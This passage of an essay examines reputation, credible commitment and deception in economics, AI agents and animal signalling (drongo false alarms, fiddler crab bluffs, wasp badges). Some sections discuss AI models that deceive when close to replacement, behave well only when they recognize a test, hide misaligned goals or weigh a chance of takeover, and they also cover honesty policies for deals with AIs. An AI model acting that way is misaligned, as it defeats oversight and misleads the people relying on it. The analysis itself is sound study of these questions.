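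Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, got a similar result by assuming that rivals suspect the chain may be following a fixed rule. They also found that a reputation is worth more when the firm has more encounters ahead and gives more weight to the future. But the chain store's reputation is for ruthlessness, so the behavior that reputation encourages need not be honesty. It can be whatever an agent profits from being known for.

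A reputation for honesty or cooperation can be worth keeping if customers suspect that the agent might be the kind that never cheats. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) gives the example of a firm that can make a high or a low effort while each customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. The firm earns 2 per period if it makes a high effort and customers buy the expensive product, and 1 if it makes a low effort and they buy the cheap one. It could earn 3 by making a low effort while customers paid the high price, so customers who are sure it is an opportunist buy the cheap product. But if customers think there is a small chance that the firm always makes a high effort, an opportunist can imitate such a firm. At worst, it earns nothing in one period, when it makes a high effort but customers expect a low one and buy the cheap product. After that, customers are convinced and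 it earns 2 per period. If it discounts future earnings by a factor *d* per period, its average payoff is therefore at least 2*d*, or 1.8 when *d* = 0.9.

This simple version leaves out firms and customers that randomize. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved the general theorem in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. If there is any chance that a long-lived player is committed to the behavior it would most like to be known for, a patient enough player earns nearly as much as if it were committed. So a few honest agents in a market can give many opportunists a reason to act honestly. The theorem doesn't apply if customers are sure that every agent is an opportunist, because they then have no honest type to mistake an opportunist for.

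A firm can also build a reputation by keeping its promises. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) model a firm that announces what it will do before each sale, while customers see only whether it kept its word in the past. A patient, opportunistic firm can then earn nearly as much as if it could commit to its actions in advance, and it can adjust its promises as its costs change. The firm must usually know what it can deliver when it makes the promise, because customers can't tell a broken promise from one that became impossible to keep. An AI agent that sincerely overestimates its abilities would therefore damage its reputation as a liar would.

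### Why reputations fade

In Mailath's simple example, customers can see how much effort the firm made. In real markets they usually see only the result, and even a careful cook sometimes serves a bad meal. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that under these conditions an opportunist can't permanently maintain a reputation for acting against its short-term interest.

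Suppose a cook who always tries hard serves a bad meal one night in ten, and one who slacks off serves a bad meal three nights in ten. Diners who are 50 percent sure that their cook always tries hard become only 25 percent sure after one bad meal, while diners who are 99 percent sure remain 97 percent sure. The better the cook's reputation, the less a night of slacking damages it, so a cook who works hard only to protect that reputation starts to slack now and then. Over the years, the bad meals become too frequent for a cook who always tries hard, and diners work out what kind of cook they have.

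This suggests that a very long good record is less reassuring than it looks if customers observe conduct poorly. It is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns average earnings counted from the start, when the distant future has little weight. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations depend on something renewing customers' doubt, for example the fact that a seller's type can occasionally change. Frequent replacement of AI models might have this effect, because customers who know that a new version may differ from the last will keep paying attention.

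### Reputation among strangers

People also help strangers they will never meet again, partly because others hear about it. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the standard model in 1998. As *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) describes it, a donor can give up an amount *c* to provide a recipient with a larger benefit *b*, and decides whether to help based on the recipient's past behavior.

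Suppose everyone helps strangers except those they know to have refused help to others, and a donor knows the recipient's record with probability *q*. Someone who always helps receives *b* and pays *c* in an average round. Someone who never helps pays nothing and receives *b* only when the donor doesn't know the record, which averages (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping pays when *b* − *c* exceeds (1 − *q*)*b*, or

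*q* > *c*/*b*

If help takes 1 unit from the donor and gives the recipient 5, a good name is worth keeping only when donors know the recipient's record more than one time in five. The probability that they know it, *q*, has the same role that *p* had in repeated trade, but here strangers punish the offender.

A customer can walk away from a cheat without harming their own reputation, but in Nowak and Sigmund's simplest model, anyone who refuses to help gets a worse record, even for refusing a known cheat. People who punish cheats therefore look like cheats themselves, and cooperation becomes unstable when people sometimes make mistakes. A community therefore needs a norm that tells people whom to help and how to judge others' actions. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* recounts that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched 4,096 possible norms and found only eight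 that sustained cooperation and resisted invasion by other strategies. These "leading eight" take the recipient's reputation into account, so refusing to help a cheat can be justified.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, let people form their own opinions and sometimes misperceive what happened. Most of the eight norms stopped being stable, and where one did evolve, frequent errors could still reduce cooperation considerably. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) explains how disagreements spread. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that Bob is a cheat and refuses to help him. Carol, who thinks well of Bob, concludes that Ann is a cheat and refuses to help her. Dan thinks well of Ann, so he now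 thinks badly of Carol, and one error has damaged the reputations of three honest people.

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) found that cooperation can become stable again if people grade each other on a scale instead of sorting everyone into good and bad, because one mistake is then less likely to ruin a good name. A shared public record would also prevent many disagreements, as long as its entries are true. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave bad reviews, apparently because they feared getting one back. One buyer received a check for more than the price of the item, along with a request not to post a complaint. AI agents that could post reviews easily might corrupt a record much faster. In *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (2021), Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues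 cite two studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other people's. The players tended to ignore outside information when it became unreliable.

### The final-period problem

An agent about to leave a market has little future trade to lose. With *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, the limit on *g*/*h* was 1.8 for an agent that expected to trade indefinitely. It falls to about 0.74 with five more sales to come and 0.18 with one more. On the last sale it is zero, so any profitable lie pays. These figures are generous because they are calculated as if customers will keep buying until the end. Customers who know when the agent will leave may stop earlier, and Selten's argument then applies unless they think the agent might be honest.

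The problem arises even if the agent doesn't know the date. If it has a 20 percent chance of being replaced after each period, *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the limit from 1.8 to about 0.51. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analyzed when an adviser who has earned trust through reliable service should exploit it. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in models of this kind a period of building trust is typically followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust. A long run of good advice could therefore come from an honest adviser or from a dishonest one waiting for a large enough prize.

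Developers replace AI models often but usually stay in business themselves. If customers hold the developer responsible for a model's behavior, the developer has good reason to keep the model honest even when it is about to be replaced, and the relevant *d* is the developer's. This works only to the extent that the developer controls what the model does. A model pursuing its own goal would have less to lose from deception as its replacement approached, regardless of the effect on the developer's reputation.

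## Theory: when restraint can be made credible

Reputation does little to protect a customer who deals with an agent only once. The agent can promise to be honest, but once it has the money it gains by breaking the promise. The economist Thomas Schelling described a solution in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a kidnapper decides he wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise. If the victim confesses to a crime of his own, the kidnapper can let him go, because each can now expose the other. Schelling called this commitment, because the victim gains by giving up an option in advance. He made the same point about companies, which benefit from their "right" to be sued because nobody would lend to a borrower they couldn't take to court.

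### The visibility condition

Suppose a customer meets an agent once and decides whether to give it a job. If the customer refuses, both get 0. If the agent does the job honestly, each gets 1. If it cheats, it gets 2 and the customer loses 1. An agent that is free to cheat will do so, and a customer who expects this will refuse.

Now suppose some agents cannot cheat. If customers can tell which ones, they deal only with those agents, who earn 1 while their unconstrained rivals earn 0. This difference is the trust premium. If customers can't see the constraint but deal anyway, a constrained agent earns 1 and a cheat earns 2, so selection favors cheats. Cheats then spread until they make up half the market. Beyond that point, customers lose on average by dealing with strangers, and trade stops.

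Real customers can sometimes tell. Suppose they recognize an unconstrained agent with probability *v* before they deal with it, and give work to everyone else. If an honest job earns *h* and cheating adds *g*, a cheat earns (1 − *v*)(*h* + *g*) on average, and a constrained agent earns *h*. Restraint is more profitable when

*v* > *g*/(*h* + *g*)

With the numbers above, honesty is more profitable only if customers recognize more than half of the cheats. If cheating added nine times the honest profit, they would have to recognize more than nine in ten. Hendrycks's agent that is told not to get caught breaking the law therefore outcompetes the law-abiding one only if partners usually can't tell them apart.

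### Honest dispositions

People usually can't remove their own ability to cheat, but some have a temperament that makes cheating hard for them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gave the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but someone known to blush has a great advantage where trust matters. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), he argued that honest dispositions can spread if others can detect them, even when detection takes some effort.

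Suppose a customer in the trust game can pay 0.2 to find out for certain whether an agent is honest. If 90 percent of agents are honest, a customer who trusts everyone earns 0.8 on average and one who checks earns 0.7. Customers stop checking, and cheats spread because they earn 2 per job. If only 70 percent are honest, trusting everyone earns 0.4 and checking earns 0.5. Customers check, cheats earn nothing, and honest agents spread. The population settles at 80 percent honest, where trusting and checking both earn 0.6. At that point about half the customers check, so cheats and honest agents earn the same.

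The share of cheats at this balance point is the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents. If a check cost 0.1 instead of 0.2, cheats would make up 10 percent of the population instead of 20. Some cheats remain as long as checking costs anything, because customers stop checking when cheats are rare. Honesty also earns nothing if fewer than 20 percent of agents are honest, because checking then costs more than it brings in and customers stay away.

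All this requires a sign of honesty that cheats can't easily copy. AI agents lack involuntary signs such as blushing, but other software may be able to read their code, which is an advantage they have over people.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied a game in which players submit computer programs to act for them, and each program can read the other before choosing. In this game, a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each side 2 and mutual defection 0, while a defector earns 3 against a cooperator, who loses 1. In the ordinary game played once, both defect.

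Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 2. A player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair of programs a program equilibrium. It doesn't depend on repeated meetings, courts or reputation.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is impractical, since one extra space in the code would end cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues warned in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that such programs would form cliques that defect against one another. Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements.

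The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each searches for a proof about what the other will do, and that depends on the other's own search. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. FairBot's code guarantees that a proof of mutual cooperation would lead both programs to cooperate. Such a proof therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

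FairBot has unlimited time to search for a proof. But in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed that the result also holds for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length, if the limit is large enough. They asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the programs would do, and around 95 percent wrongly guessed that the programs would defect.

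Critch and colleagues also examined a more generous program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, because a proof that both will defect would cause both to defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that the suspicious program defects against the generous one, which cooperates. Transparency can therefore end cooperation that depended on giving others the benefit of the doubt. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to become transparent to adopt the suspicious rule first, and cooperate once they have evidence that the other side will.

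Under that rule an agent must also be easy to understand. An honest program gains nothing from its honesty if its code is too tangled for others to analyze in time.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write such programs. They told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Before each round, agents could read their opponent's code from the previous round. The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents, and exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type would spread if higher scorers multiplied. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a game about collecting colored coins on a grid, the plain score-maximizers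 displaced both. Readable code therefore reduced the advantage of deception in these games, but did not ensure that honest agents would prevail.

### Why neural networks are harder to trust

The agents in that experiment wrote short Python programs, which others could read. The agents themselves are language models, neural networks whose behavior depends on billions of numerical weights. A customer can't tell from the weights whether a model will cheat, and nobody can use them to prove that it won't. Developers also keep the weights of many leading models secret. Even if a developer published them, a customer would need assurance that the agent they were dealing with was running those weights.

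Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They proved that if each player could replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, the stable outcomes (leaving aside players who randomize) are exactly those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore defect. This is the strictest form of the visibility condition, and it also applies to models that behave well only when they recognize a test.

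Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation, however. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs and varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity a signal removed. When programs required 80 percent confidence before cooperating, every population defected if the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty and cooperated if it removed 48 percent. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when the signal removed all uncertainty. The exact figures depend on the eight programs, but they suggest that a small improvement in transparency could sometimes greatly increase cooperation.

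A program can also simulate its opponent instead of reading it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. The method works even on opponents that are hard to interpret, but it needs a copy of the opponent that behaves as the real one would. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explores cooperation between agents that can observe only how similar they are. Two agents built on the same language model might use this, though their owners may have given them very different instructions.

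### Bonds, audits and other substitutes

Even if an agent's weights can't be read, its operator can still restrict what the agent can do or make cheating expensive. Suppose the operator deposits a bond with a third party and loses it if customers prove that the agent lied. If customers catch a lie with probability *p*, a bond of *g*/*p* removes the expected gain from a lie worth *g*. A lie worth $18 requires a bond of $90 if customers catch one lie in five, and $900 if they catch one in fifty. An honest operator gets the bond back, unlike an entry fee. The bond also solves the final-period problem if the third party holds it for some time after the last sale. But someone has to judge complaints fairly, and honest operators without much money may not be able to afford a large enough bond.

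An audit raises *v*, the chance that customers recognize an unconstrained agent before they deal with it. An auditor with access to the model and the software around it can check far more than a customer can. The reliability of the result depends on how independent the auditor is and how well it can disguise tests as ordinary work, and the result may no longer hold after the agent's next update. Logs work after the fact by raising *p*. An AI agent can leave a complete record of its messages and purchases, which few human traders do. The record deters lies only if the agent can't alter it and someone compares it with the facts.

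Limited permissions come closest to Schelling's idea, because they remove the option altogether. If a payment system lets an agent spend at most $200, the agent can't spend $5,000, whatever its weights would lead it to do. The limit is in ordinary code that outsiders can inspect. But an agent that negotiates or gives advice must be free to write sentences, some of which may be false. Permissions can therefore prevent theft much more easily than lying.

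Legal liability gives operators the equivalent of a company's right to be sued. A customer who can recover losses from the operator needs to trust the agent less. Liability fails if the customer can't find the operator or prove the lie, or if the operator has no money. *Law-Following AI 3* adds that AI systems that serve their principals faithfully may have reasons to break the law for them, which makes promises about the future harder to believe.

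### Promises made to AI systems

Sometimes the AI system is the party that needs assurance. A developer might want to pay a model to reveal that its goals differ from the developer's, or to do its best on a test of dangerous abilities. But developers routinely put models in made-up situations to see how they behave, so a model has good reason to suspect that such an offer is another test.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes three remedies. Developers would never deceive models about deals of this kind. They would adopt a special string of text and always tell the truth when that string is present. They would also compensate models that are harmed by helping people, especially if those models had been deceived.

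Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. The company promises not to deceive models intentionally in any statement between two "honesty tags", and filters the tags out of what users type. It logs every known use of the tags, and a compliance officer publishes a report each quarter. It stores the weights of deployed models so that it can compensate them later. The policy makes exceptions for pretraining data and for models that must withstand any input. The company would train those models not to rely on the tags.

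A model would also need reason to believe that the policy exists. Both documents rely partly on public discussion. A model trained on internet text might have read a great deal of argument about the policy, and that much text would be hard to forge. A cryptographic signature may not help much, because the model would probably need outside tools to check it, and the developer controls the tools. Past conduct is also evidence. Finnveden criticizes an experiment in which researchers put a model in a situation much like a deal and did not follow through when the model confessed. He praises a later one in which the researchers kept their main commitments.

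The main objection is that nobody can enforce these promises. Forethought acknowledges that no laws protect AI systems from fraud. The company writes the policy, employs the compliance officer and selects the model's training data. In Schelling's terms, it has not given up the option of cheating. The promise is still somewhat credible if the company expects to bargain with later models that will know how it treated earlier ones, and if employees would expose a breach. That may be enough for small deals, but it is weak support for large ones. Redwood Research also concedes that compensation must have a ceiling. No company could pay a model anything comparable to an 80 percent chance of taking over the world.

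*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests a partial remedy. The developer would sign contracts with selected people, who would promise to use what they receive for the model's benefit. The model could not sue either party, but courts already enforce contracts between people and companies, so it would have to trust the selected people rather than the developer.

### What restraint costs

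An agent that gives up an option can't use it when circumstances change. The buyer with the $200 limit will miss a $300 bargain. Forethought's draft describes the same difficulty for developers, who may come to regret a firm commitment but would badly damage trust by breaking it. The draft suggests committing more firmly to some rules than to others, and stating how each rule can be changed. This preserves some flexibility, but a promise that is easy to change is also less reassuring.

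Rivals can exploit the same restraint that customers reward. A seller's agent that can't lie may attract buyers, but if a buyer asks for its lowest acceptable price, it must reveal the price or refuse to answer, while a rival's agent can bluff. A program that always cooperates loses to any program that defects. FairBot avoids this by cooperating only with programs that will cooperate with it. A conditional commitment is therefore safer, but the agent must be able to verify what its partner will do.

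Commitment also makes threats credible. Suppose two programs must agree on how to split $10, and get nothing if they fail. If one visibly refuses anything less than $9, the other does best to accept $1. Tennenholtz proved that programs that punish any deviation can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others treated it as badly as they could. These outcomes include both fair and very unequal bargains.

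Even a promise that sounds generous can harm customers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. If every shop does so, none can win customers by cutting its price, because the others will match the cut at once, so all can charge what a monopolist would.

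## Field observation: how often animals deceive one another

Nobody knows what share of animal signals are false. Biologists have good counts for only a few species, and those counts vary widely. In one population of fiddler crabs, about 7 percent of males carry a claw that looks stronger than it is, while in other populations the share is between 10 and 45 percent. These figures fit Kane and Zollman's simulations, in which a steady minority of signalers lie. But in theory a signal can also survive when most of its uses are false, and the alarm calls of some birds may come closer to that.

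### How biologists identify a false signal

Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, judge what a signal means by how animals use it. Callers usually give an alarm call when a predator is near, and listeners usually flee, so biologists infer that the call means "predator". The call is deceptive if a listener flees when no predator is near and the caller benefits. If the caller doesn't benefit, the call is an error. Searcy and Nowicki don't count silence as deception. A bird that calls only when it finds more food than it can eat isn't deceiving others when it eats a small find quietly, because its calls are still accurate.

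To measure how common deception is, an observer has to check many signals against the facts, including the honest ones. This is fairly easy with a crab's claw, because a researcher can measure how hard it pinches. Courtship signals are harder to check because the researcher may not know what females are listening for. Large male frogs tend to have deeper croaks, so a small male with a deep croak is deceptive if females are judging size, but accurate if they are judging age and he is old.

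Searcy and Nowicki leave out the many one-time observations. Blue jays, for example, have imitated hawks near food, apparently to make other birds leave. *Vocal mimicry in Corvids*, a survey of mimicry in crows and their relatives, found mostly anecdotal evidence for this use and drew no conclusion about what the mimicry is for.

Even careful counts can understate or overstate how common deception is. A deception that fools its victims may also fool the biologist, who then records the signal as honest. But biologists are also more likely to spend years studying a bird known to deceive than one that isn't. *When honesty and cheating pay off* lists bluffing in mantis shrimps, fiddler crabs and goldfinches, and males or females that pass for the other sex in sunfish, damselflies and garter snakes. These cases show that deception occurs in very different animals, but averaging them wouldn't give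 a rate for animals in general.

### Signals as manipulation

Biologists have changed their minds several times about how often animals are likely to deceive one another. Many early students of animal behavior treated communication as a cooperative exchange of information, sometimes for the good of the species. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs objected that natural selection favors behavior that helps the animal performing it. They argued that animals signal to manipulate one another, and that any information they share "is likely to be false information".

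Searcy and Nowicki accept the objection but find a flaw in the alternative. If signals carried no useful information, receivers would ignore them and the signals would disappear. Yet animals signal constantly, most of all in fights, where their interests are most opposed.

In 1984, Krebs and Dawkins gave receivers a larger role, describing them as mind readers that use another animal's behavior to predict what it will do next. Senders and receivers are then in an arms race, each evolving in response to the other. In *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception* (2019), Searcy and Nowicki expect this process to leave signals reliable on average, except possibly those that exploit a bias in the receiver's senses. In their book, they similarly concluded from the evidence that animal communication is largely reliable, and argued that this reliability is what allows deceivers to flourish.

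### The receiver's rule

How much lying a receiver should put up with depends on the two mistakes it can make. Suppose a bird feeding on the ground hears an alarm call. If the alarm is true, fleeing saves *B*. If it is false, fleeing loses *C*, such as the food the bird drops. When a share *f* of alarms are false, fleeing gains the bird (1 − *f*)*B* − *fC* on average. Responding therefore pays as long as

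*f* < *B*/(*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 20 and *C* = 1, the limit is 20/21, or about 95 percent. Even if nine alarms in ten are false, the bird gains an average of 1.1 each time it flees, so the alarm still counts as honest. This is why frequent lying can persist. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a paper on capuchin monkeys, gives the same reasoning in words, and Searcy and Nowicki agree that deception can be the norm.

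The limit falls as *B* and *C* get closer in value. If the dropped food is worth 5 instead of 1, the limit is 80 percent. If *B* and *C* are equal, receivers should stop responding once half the signals are false.

The rule gives the maximum share of false signals that receivers should tolerate. The actual share may be far lower because senders have few chances to lie or little to gain. The rule also assumes that true and false signals look the same. Often they are only similar, and the receiver must decide how convincing a signal has to be before it responds. A strict receiver ignores most false signals but also ignores some true ones. If ignoring a true signal could be fatal, the receiver does better to respond even to unconvincing signals and be fooled more often, which biologists call adaptive gullibility.

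Receivers may also use what they know about the sender. *Who do you trust?* found that Siberian jays judge whether a warning is reliable by their social relationship with the caller, so they can avoid some deception without first being fooled by each caller.

### Drongos and their false alarms

The best-studied false alarms come from the fork-tailed drongo, an African bird that steals part of its food. In the Kalahari Desert, drongos follow foraging animals, especially meerkats and birds called pied babblers. The drongos give true alarms when they see a predator. But when one of these animals finds something large to eat, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food once its owner has run for cover.

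The biologist Tom Flower followed 50 drongos for eleven months. According to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, stolen food supplied about a quarter of their calories, and half the thefts involved a false alarm. If those thefts brought in as much food as the others, false alarms supplied about an eighth of the drongos' calories. The true figure may be lower, because the University of Cape Town reports that drongos used false alarms most often to take small, low-value items from species larger than themselves. This choice of target is consistent with the idea that an animal should tolerate more false alarms when it has little to lose by fleeing. But larger animals are also harder to rob by force, which could explain the choice equally well.

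These figures measure how much drongos gain by stealing, not what share of their alarms are false. Measuring that share would also require counting the true alarms.

A drongo spends several hours a day with the same victims, so they have many chances to learn that it lies. In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (2014), Flower and two colleagues investigated why its false alarms keep working. They watched 64 drongos for nearly 850 hours and recorded 688 attempted thefts. Each drongo had 9 to 32 kinds of alarm call. Of the 51 kinds they had recorded in false alarms, six were the drongos' own and 45 imitated other species.

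The researchers then gave food to babblers and played them recordings. Babblers took longer to start eating again after an imitated alarm than after one of the drongo's own alarms, whether the drongo was imitating a babbler or a starling. In a second experiment, 22 babblers heard sets of three alarms at 20-minute intervals. They reacted more briefly to the third alarm when all three were the same, but for as long as before when the third was of a different kind.

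Wild drongos behave as if they exploit this. In 151 cases where a drongo tried to rob the same target again, it changed its call about 74 percent of the time, and it was more likely to change after a failure. Drongos that changed their call after a failure succeeded more often than those that repeated it. That last result is weaker evidence than the playback experiments because it comes from only 60 attempts, and the drongos chose when to switch, so the attempts may have differed in other ways.

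Babblers seem to judge each kind of call separately, so when one call has been false too often, the drongo can switch to another that has been false less often. The drongo may also hide its false alarms among another species' true ones by imitating that species. Suppose a drongo gives 30 false alarms and one true one, so that about 97 percent are false, above the 95 percent limit. If the babblers also hear nine true alarms from starlings and can't tell them from the drongo's imitations, only 75 percent of the alarms they hear are false, and they should keep fleeing.

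Flower and his colleagues doubt that this will work forever. Victims might learn a drongo's whole repertoire, or recognize the individual drongo and distrust it whatever call it uses. But a babbler that ignored drongos altogether would lose the benefit of having one on guard, which lets babblers keep watch less and find more food. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes false alarms as something babblers must tolerate in exchange for better protection from predators.

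Drongos are probably unusual. According to The Conversation's *Cunning drongo cries wolf in the 'language' of other species*, alarm calls are common among animals, but their deceptive use is much rarer, and drongos are probably the best example of it.

### Bluffing in fights

Unlike drongos, which deceive other species, some animals deceive members of their own, most clearly in fights, where each side gains if the other backs down.

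Mantis shrimps are crustaceans that live in cavities in shallow tropical seas and fight over them with heavy blows. An animal threatens a rival by spreading its striking limbs and lifting its head. Just after it molts, its shell is too soft for it to hit hard or withstand a blow. Eldridge Adams and Roy Caldwell reported in 1990 that newly molted mantis shrimps threaten intruders anyway, and that the bluff can work. Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons later built a mathematical model that, according to a University of Rochester account, proves bluffing can be part of a stable system of communication. The threat stays believable partly because each animal is soft for only a short time, so most threats come from animals able to carry them out.

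Male fiddler crabs have one enormous claw, which they use to fight other males and wave to attract females. A male that loses this claw grows a new one of similar length, but it is permanently lighter and weaker. Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported in 2000 that such males could still deter rivals whose claws were stronger.

Reaney, Milner and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success*, counted the bluffers, males with weak regrown claws, in an Australian species of fiddler crab. They caught every male in 25 one-square-meter plots, and 20 of the 269 males, or 7.4 percent, had regrown claws. The share was 3.9 percent among small males and 10.7 percent among large ones. Males with regrown claws waved at females as often as other males did, so roughly 7 percent of waves came from weak claws.

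Other males didn't seem to notice which claws were regrown. In half an hour of observation, wandering males challenged 36 percent of residents with regrown claws and 31 percent of those with original claws, a difference that could easily be chance. But the bluffers were worse at keeping their burrows. Reaney and colleagues watched 27 pairs of neighbors of similar size, and the male with the regrown claw left his burrow first in 20 of them. When the researchers moved males away from their burrows, most of those with original claws got a new burrow by evicting another male, while most bluffers took an empty one or evicted a female.

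Females approached bluffers at least as readily as other males, but none of the 33 matings that Reaney and colleagues saw involved a bluffer. They suggest that bluffers end up with worse burrows, which females inspect before mating. The sample is small, so even if bluffers had mated in proportion to their numbers, there would have been about an 8 percent chance of seeing none in 33 matings.

Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, found that male fiddler crabs' regrown claws closed with less force than original claws of the same length. In fights against intruders with original claws, residents with original claws won 92 of 98, while residents with regrown claws won 24 of 34. As intruders, males with regrown claws did no worse than other males. Lailvaux and colleagues' explanation is that an intruder can pick an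 opponent he is likely to beat, but a resident has to face anyone who challenges him, including rivals who aren't deterred by his bluff.

The receiver's rule helps explain why crabs back down from rivals with large claws at all. Here *B* is the harm a male avoids by backing down from a strong rival, and *C* is the value of the burrow he gives up by backing down from a weak one. If 7.4 percent of claws are weak, he should back down unless the burrow is worth more than about 12 times the harm. If 45 percent are weak, that threshold falls to about 1.2 times the harm. So males have more reason to test one another where regrown claws are common.

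Some crabs do challenge rivals with large claws. In *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, a study of another species, males bluffing with regrown claws behaved aggressively but surrendered if a fight escalated. They chose smaller opponents and preferred those with the large claw on the opposite side from their own, because two such crabs can't grip each other's claws tightly. Yet one male with an original claw evicted a resident whose regrown claw was 42.7 percent longer than his own. Such challenges limit what bluffers can gain.

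### Policing status badges

Female paper wasps have black facial markings that rivals can read before a fight. If any wasp could grow them, these markings would seem even easier to fake than a claw. According to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale found in 2004 that larger and higher-ranking wasps had more spots with wavier edges. They also painted some wasps' faces with model-airplane paint. Fights got worse when the paint created a false pattern, but not when it left the pattern unchanged.

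Wasps seem to react to a mismatch between a rival's face and its behavior, not merely to the strange look of a painted face. They can detect the mismatch only by testing the rival in a fight. In *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) changed the face and the behavior independently. Wasps that looked strong but acted weak received more aggression than any other group. Wasps that looked weak but acted strong received little aggression but had trouble dominating their rivals, who refused to submit. Wasps altered to both look and act stronger had neither problem.

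*Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* found quicker policing in a fish that lives in cooperative groups and can darken or lighten a stripe on its face. Fish whose stripe the researchers had darkened received 2.6 times as much aggression as unaltered fish. Fish with a paler stripe received 1.5 times as much, so even fish that understated their status were attacked more.

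In all these experiments the researchers made the false badges themselves, so the results explain why natural cheats would do badly but don't measure how many there are. The strength of the punishment probably matters. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes a computer model inspired by the wasps, in which signals stayed honest when punishment was harsh but deception persisted when it was mild.

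Punishment is needed only where interests conflict. *Why not lie?* describes a signaling game played by pairs of captive blue jays, in which the same species was honest or deceptive depending on its incentives. When both birds gained from the same outcome, the signaler was honest whether the cost of signaling was low or high. When their interests conflicted, signalers deceived their partners if the cost was low, and did so much less when the researchers raised it.

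### Mimicry between predators and prey

Searcy and Nowicki concentrate on signals within a species, because nobody expects a predator and its prey to cooperate. Some animals live by deceiving other species. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes of female *Photinus* fireflies and eat the males that come looking for a mate. A male that responds to a flash mates if it is true and dies if it is false. If he loses ten times as much by dying as he gains by mating, he should stop responding once more than 9 percent of flashes are false.

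Harmless animals that look dangerous can deceive much more often. Several harmless snakes in the Americas have bright rings like those of venomous coral snakes, a form of deception called Batesian mimicry. Every mimic sends a false signal, but whether a predator should avoid ringed snakes depends on the share of mimics among those it meets. If a bite could kill the predator and other food is easy to find, it should leave ringed snakes alone even when most are harmless. Where no coral snakes live, every ringed snake is harmless, so a predator gains nothing by avoiding them.

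David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig tested this prediction in the United States in 2001. They set out replicas of ringed and plain snakes in places with and without coral snakes. Predators avoided the ringed replicas only where coral snakes lived.

Biologists still disagreed about coral snake mimicry in general, because the ranges and numbers of the snakes didn't always seem to fit the theory. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016) compared the ranges, colors and ancestry of snakes throughout the Americas in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*. They found that the presence of coral snakes predicts where harmless species evolve the warning colors.

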